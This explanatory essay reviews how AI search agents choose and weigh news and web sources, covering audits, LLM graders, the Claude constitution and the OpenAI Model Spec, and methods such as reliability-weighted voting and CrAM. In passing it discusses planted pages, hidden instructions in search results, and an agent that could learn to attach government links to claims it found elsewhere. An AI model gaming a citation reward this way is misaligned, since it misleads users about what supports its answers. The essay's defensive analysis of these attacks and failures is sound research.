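News is a hard test for these tools because it is too recent for a model to have learned in training. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all of them were bad at citing news.

Chatbots have since become good at finding news facts. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six of them over two weeks in February 2026. Each day they wrote multiple-choice questions from new BBC articles in six languages, and they collected 12,600 answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. In a later one-day check without answer options, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average.

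More than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbots found the wrong source or no relevant one. When they found the right page, they almost always gave the right answer. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the BBC article, so a chatbot could be marked wrong for accurately reporting a different figure from another outlet.

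Chatbots that had answered 88–96% of the normal questions correctly scored between 19% and 70% when the questions contained a subtle false detail. The weakest accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

A chatbot can also report a fact correctly and give the user no idea who published it. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a September 2026 audit of 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. Of these answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, but only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard, which ran the audit, sells reliability labels for news sites, so it has an interest in showing that users need them.

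Ordinary search isn't necessarily safer than AI chatbots. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test in which NewsGuard and the American public radio network NPR used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

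### What audits can't show

An audit of final citations alone can't show whether a weak source reflects the model's choice or the search results it was given. If an agent cites a weak blog, it may have passed over a government page, or the blog may have been the best result available. Amani and colleagues could see the full list of results, and found that search tools returned on average only 5 to 14 web addresses per query, depending on the platform.

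Seo and colleagues found that differences between companies explained 96% of the variation in how often models cited unsuitable sources, while differences between models from the same company explained less than 4%. They suspect the search engine is the main cause. But each company also trains its own models and writes their instructions, so the result doesn't prove this.

Changing the search engine while keeping the same model gives clearer evidence. Jin and colleagues did this with two versions of DeepSeek 3.2. The version that doesn't reason before answering scored 70.1 for source quality with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee. The reasoning version scored 75.8 with Tavily and 74.1 with Gensee. In one case with Tavily, it searched again because the first results had missed some of the user's requirements. So a better search engine can help, but a model can also make up for a poor one.

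Audits this large also depend on language models as graders. Seo used GPT-4o mini, which had almost no agreement with human assessors when Landrove and colleagues asked it to rate the credibility of health pages. In Seo's audit, it agreed well with people on all five of its tasks (kappa of 0.79 to 0.88), including checking whether a page supported the claim. One likely reason is that it never had to rate credibility directly. For suitability, it identified each source's subject and type, and the fixed table supplied the score.

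In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) also had their grader, based on GPT-5.2, sort sources by type, using rules that journalists and policy specialists had helped write. The specialists agreed closely with one another on source type (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the grader matched them fairly well. But a grader trained to follow experts also reproduces their disputed choices. The NewsBench rules, for example, classify Al Jazeera as state-controlled and the BBC as independent.

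Even a fairly accurate grader can distort the results. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of good citations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 10% of a tool's citations are bad, the grader will mark 18% as bad. If 40% are bad, it will mark 42%. The better tool still scores better, but its failure rate looks almost twice as high as it is. Comparisons between tools are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, provided the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes with each tool.

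Seo and colleagues couldn't retrieve 36.8% of the citations, often because sites blocked their program. Forums and social media were the hardest to retrieve, so the true share of unsuitable sources is probably higher than 27.1%.

Citation quality also doesn't show whether an answer helped the user. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs that mostly didn't support their answers. A user who only read the answer would have been equally well informed by any of the models, but checking it would have required the NIH page.

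## What have developers and researchers done to improve these judgements?

Developers instruct models to be careful about sources. These instructions are broad, and published evaluations hardly test them. Researchers have changed how systems weigh retrieved documents and the training of the models that read those documents. These methods have worked in experiments, but most need a good estimate of which sources are reliable.

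### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic trains Claude with the help of a constitution, a document that describes the values and behavior it wants. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites", but they say it can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. The passage gives no test for recognizing a low-quality website. This fits the constitution's general preference for good judgement over fixed rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. Askell and colleagues accept that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate.

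OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Where people disagree, models should give positions attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance usually matches the evidence, but not always, as the early support for ego depletion showed.

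OpenAI illustrates recency with a user who asks for the population of Paraguay. It faults the answer 6,109,644, from the 2022 national census, as likely out of date. It approves an answer from a web search of about 6,972,807 for January 2025, which the website Worldometer calculated from United Nations data. The second figure is 14% higher, and Paraguay's population would have had to grow by at least 4% a year to close that gap. Very few countries grow that fast, so the two sources probably started from different estimates of the 2022 population. A better answer would give both figures and mention the conflict.

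Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its apps, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, instructs Claude to admit when its knowledge may be out of date and point the user to web search. The prompt has no rule for choosing among search results, though the search tool may have its own instructions. It does instruct Claude to direct people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA's, which is permanently disconnected. An instruction like this works well for a single outdated fact, but someone must first notice that the fact is outdated.

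Both companies have more precise rules for handling commands on web pages than for handling factual claims. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions in a search result as information, and OpenAI gives text from tools no authority to direct the model. Neither rule helps when a page states something false. Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar imbalance in the SearchGEO test, where it resisted hidden instructions better than false reports.

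### What the user is really after

The constitution distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them and from "background desiderata", the standards a user wouldn't think to mention. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. Likewise, a patient who asks what a trial found may be trying to choose a treatment, and would want to hear about a later warning about heart risks.

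In August 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Such premises had misled several chatbots in the February 2026 test on BBC news. The company revised the spec again on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

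Context could help an agent decide which source is useful. If it remembers that the user is a journalist, it has a reason to keep the drug maker's press release. But the journalist may also have migraines and be asking as a patient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new guidance tells models not to overgeneralize from context or let it override the details of a request. It also warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Askell and colleagues give a similar warning. When the choice of source depends on the user's aim and that aim is unclear, it is often best to ask.

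Mowshowitz finds the October version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and criticizes many of its new examples for having obvious answers. The same criticism applies to the advice on sources, since preferring a reliable page to an unreliable one is obvious. The choice is harder when a recent page contradicts an official one, or when the best-informed page belongs to the seller.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a separate principle called "No other objectives", under which models should optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This principle covers the company's own motives, so an assistant could follow it and still repeat a sales pitch it found on the web.

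### Anthropic's agents and the content farms

In June 2025 Anthropic described how it had built a research system in which several agents search at once. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes its account of an early failure. Human testers noticed that the agents consistently chose content farms, which mass-produce low-quality articles to attract search traffic, over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs.

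Anthropic added rules of thumb about source quality to the agents' prompts and reported that this "helped resolve this issue", but didn't say how much. Anthropic later published a prompt for these agents that lists warning signs such as news aggregators, unnamed sources, marketing language and cherry-picked data. The prompt instructs them to report such problems along with their findings, so the lead agent can take them into account.

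Anthropic also had a language model grade the system's output. Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's account, lists source quality as one of the five grading criteria. But it was people who caught the content farms. If the grading model overrates the same pages as the agent, it will miss the agent's mistakes, so developers can't rely on automatic grading alone.

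Judgements of personal blogs vary. TREC's assessors tended to put them near the bottom for credibility, and the scoring table used by Seo and colleagues gives blogs the lowest mark for medicine, but Anthropic's testers counted some of them among the best sources. All three judgements could be right, because a blog's value depends on its author and subject.

### Do published evaluations test the instructions?

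OpenAI has published a general test of whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 parts of the document. Each conversation comes with a note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades every response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response counts as compliant if the median grade is 6 or 7.

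| Model | Responses that comply |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

We can learn little about source choice from these percentages because Guo and Wolfe report no separate score for it. The test has fewer than three conversations for each part of the Spec, and most are simple, everyday ones. It didn't yet include agentic settings, which OpenAI measures internally, and Guo and Wolfe planned to cover more tool use. The grader is also one of the models in the table and received the highest score. The test dates from March 2026, so it doesn't cover the August and October revisions.

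OpenAI cautions that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). For now, the best public evidence on whether models follow this kind of guidance comes from outside audits of the pages they cite. Those audits weren't designed to test the guidance, and they can't separate its effect from the search engine's.

### Cross-checking sources and weighting their votes

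Instructions leave the weighing of sources to the model. A program can do some of it instead. In 2024, Hwang, Park and colleagues proposed a method called reliability-aware RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. It estimates how reliable each source is without anyone supplying the right answers:

1. The system puts a set of questions to each source separately, and a model writes an answer from that source's documents.
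2. For each question, the sources vote. At first every vote counts equally.
3. The system scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answers.
4. It repeats the vote with more weight for the higher-scoring sources, then updates the scores, until they settle.
5. When a user asks a new question, the system consults a few sources that are both reliable and relevant, and takes a weighted vote among their answers.

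A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose two strong sources each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, three weak ones each answer 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. The table shows the first two votes, with weights from the earlier formula, ln(r / (1 − r)). The last column shows the first vote if all three weak sources instead copy their answers from one page that is right 60% of the time.

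| | True reliability | After the first vote | After the second vote | First vote, weak sources are copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for each strong source | 90% | 86% | 91% | 58% |
| Estimate for each weak source | 60% | 68% | 63% | 100% |
| Winning answer is right | | 88% | 93% | 60% |

When the sources are independent, the first vote already separates the strong sources from the weak ones. If the two strong sources agree, they can then outvote the three weak ones, and accuracy rises from 88% to 93%. The estimates also move close to the true values.

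Copying reverses the result because the three copies win every vote. The system then rates them as never wrong and the strong sources as little better than chance. Repeating the vote makes this worse, because the copies now have more weight. A seller who controls several sites could cause this on purpose. The method therefore needs to detect shared origins before it counts votes, which is hard when a language model has reworded the copies.

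Hwang and colleagues found that their system outperformed the methods they compared it with when sources differed in reliability. If all sources are equally reliable, weighting them by reliability makes no difference. The system also needs enough overlap between sources to compare them, which is more likely for national news than for a council meeting covered by only one local paper.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related defense against planted pages. The system checks which retrieved documents contradict one another and looks for the largest set without contradictions, favoring documents with a better reliability signal, such as a high search rank. Under certain assumptions, the method provably resists an attacker who controls a limited number of documents. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who supplies most of the results. Search rank is also a misleading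 signal if a seller has already pushed planted pages to the top.

### Lowering the attention paid to doubtful documents

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changes how the model processes documents instead of combining separate answers. When a language model processes text, components called attention heads assign weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next step. CrAM reduces the weights on documents with low credibility scores, without retraining the model.

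The researchers identified the most influential attention heads by taking questions where a false document had led the model towards a wrong answer, blocking one head's attention to that document, and measuring how far the probability of the wrong answer fell. In those heads, CrAM then multiplies the attention on each document by its credibility score and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

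Suppose one attention head gives a weight of 0.3 to a true document, 0.5 to a false one and 0.2 to the rest of the prompt. The true document has a credibility score of 1 and the false one 0.1. Multiplying each document's weight by its score gives 0.3 and 0.05, while the rest of the prompt stays at 0.2. Dividing these weights by their total, 0.55, gives about 0.55, 0.09 and 0.36, so the false document's share falls from 50% to about 9%.

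Deng and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B, on two sets of factual questions with false documents among the search results. CrAM improved performance by more than 20% and did better than training the models for the task. In part of the study, the researchers used their knowledge of which documents were false to supply ideal credibility scores, which a working search agent doesn't have.

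If the two scores in the example were swapped, the true document's share would fall from 30% to 4%, and the false one's would rise to 68%. Such a mistake is realistic, since TREC's assessors rated many harmful health pages as credible, and GPT-4o mini's ratings had almost no relation to theirs. CrAM also requires access to a model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't add it themselves.

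CrAM and reliability-aware RAG also use scores that don't change with what the user wants, so if the patient and the journalist both retrieved the drug maker's press release, the systems would misjudge it for one of them. A system could instead score each claim for each question, but then it would have to make the judgement that the score was meant to replace.

### Training models to weigh and choose sources

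Training can teach a model to use credibility information in its input. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) added credibility labels to the passages in their training examples, along with explanations of how to use the labels when answering. Models trained this way gave the labels more weight when passages conflicted. Like CrAM, these models depend on someone supplying the right labels.

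Schuster and colleagues' 2026 method for training against repetition needs no labels, but it corrects only one mistake. Adding context can also help, without any training. Descriptions of publishers slightly improved fact-checking on CONFACT, and stating a price made shopping agents rely less on a site's name. Warnings that a record is incomplete are less dependable, because they can bring back false alarms.

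Choosing sources, which involves deciding what to search for and which results to open, is a different skill from weighing them. Developers often teach it by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries many searches and is rewarded when they turn out well. The developers of Search-R1 had it search Wikipedia and rewarded it for a correct final answer. This training did not reward it for telling reliable websites from unreliable ones, which may be why it answered so confidently from dubious pages in the DeepStress test.

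Even on the open web, rewarding correct answers only weakly teaches an agent to choose good sources. Suppose official pages have the right answer to 90% of the training questions, forum posts have it for 85%, and each correct answer earns one point. An agent that always uses the forum scores only 0.05 points less per question, on average, than one that always uses official pages. If forum posts are easier to find, the agent may never learn to look for the official page. The training questions need to include many where the page that is easiest to find is wrong.

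Developers can also reward a model directly for the sources it cites. *DR Tulu* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, trained an open research agent with grading criteria that changed during training, and part of the agent's reward was for citations. This is closer to what users need than a reward for short answers alone, but a citation can support a claim and still come from a poor source.

Rewarding respectable sources alone carries the opposite risk. In Seo and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 cited mostly suitable sources, but they often didn't support its claims. An agent rewarded only for the type of source it cites could learn to attach government links to claims it found elsewhere. A sound reward would cover the answer, the support for each claim and the suitability of the source. Anthropic's experience with content farms suggests that developers would also have to check the reward against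 human judgement.

### What strict filters lose

The simplest remedy is to remove every page whose source isn't known to be reliable. This filtering helped greatly in Yao and colleagues' experiment but hardly at all on CONFACT. It also removes good pages from sources that nobody has rated.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on what else the agent has found. Suppose a user asks whether the water in a small town is safe today, and the only page with an answer comes from an unknown site. Careful local sites are right 80% of the time, careless ones 40%, and without the page the user can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. If s is the share of unknown sites that are careful, following the page is right with probability:

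0.8s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.4s

This is better than guessing when s is greater than 25%, so a strict filter would then make the user worse off on average, even though it removes many bad pages. If a national health agency that is right 90% of the time also answers the question, the unknown page adds little, and the filter does almost no harm.

The calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad. If drinking unsafe water is much worse than buying bottled water unnecessarily, the agent shouldn't rely on an unknown page that calls the water safe, but a warning from the same page may be reason enough to be careful. A single threshold for trusting all claims from a source would miss this difference. Another option is to give no answer, which OpenAI's guidance ranks above a wrong answer, even a hedged one.

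Cross-checking can also undervalue minority views. If one hospital is the first to report that the migraine drug causes heart trouble, while twenty older pages still call it safe, a system that scores sources by agreement will count the report as an error and give the hospital less weight. Yet the report is most valuable before other sources have confirmed it. Most lone dissenters are wrong, so an agent shouldn't simply believe the hospital either. It could look for the data behind the report and tell the user that a single source has raised a concern.

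A rule that admits only established sites gives a new specialist site no way to build a record, and it favors large publishers regardless of the quality of a particular page. Agents can reduce these problems by reading unrated pages and checking whether other sources support their claims, rather than excluding the pages from the start. If an agent finds no other support for a claim, it can still report the claim, name the site and say that it found none.
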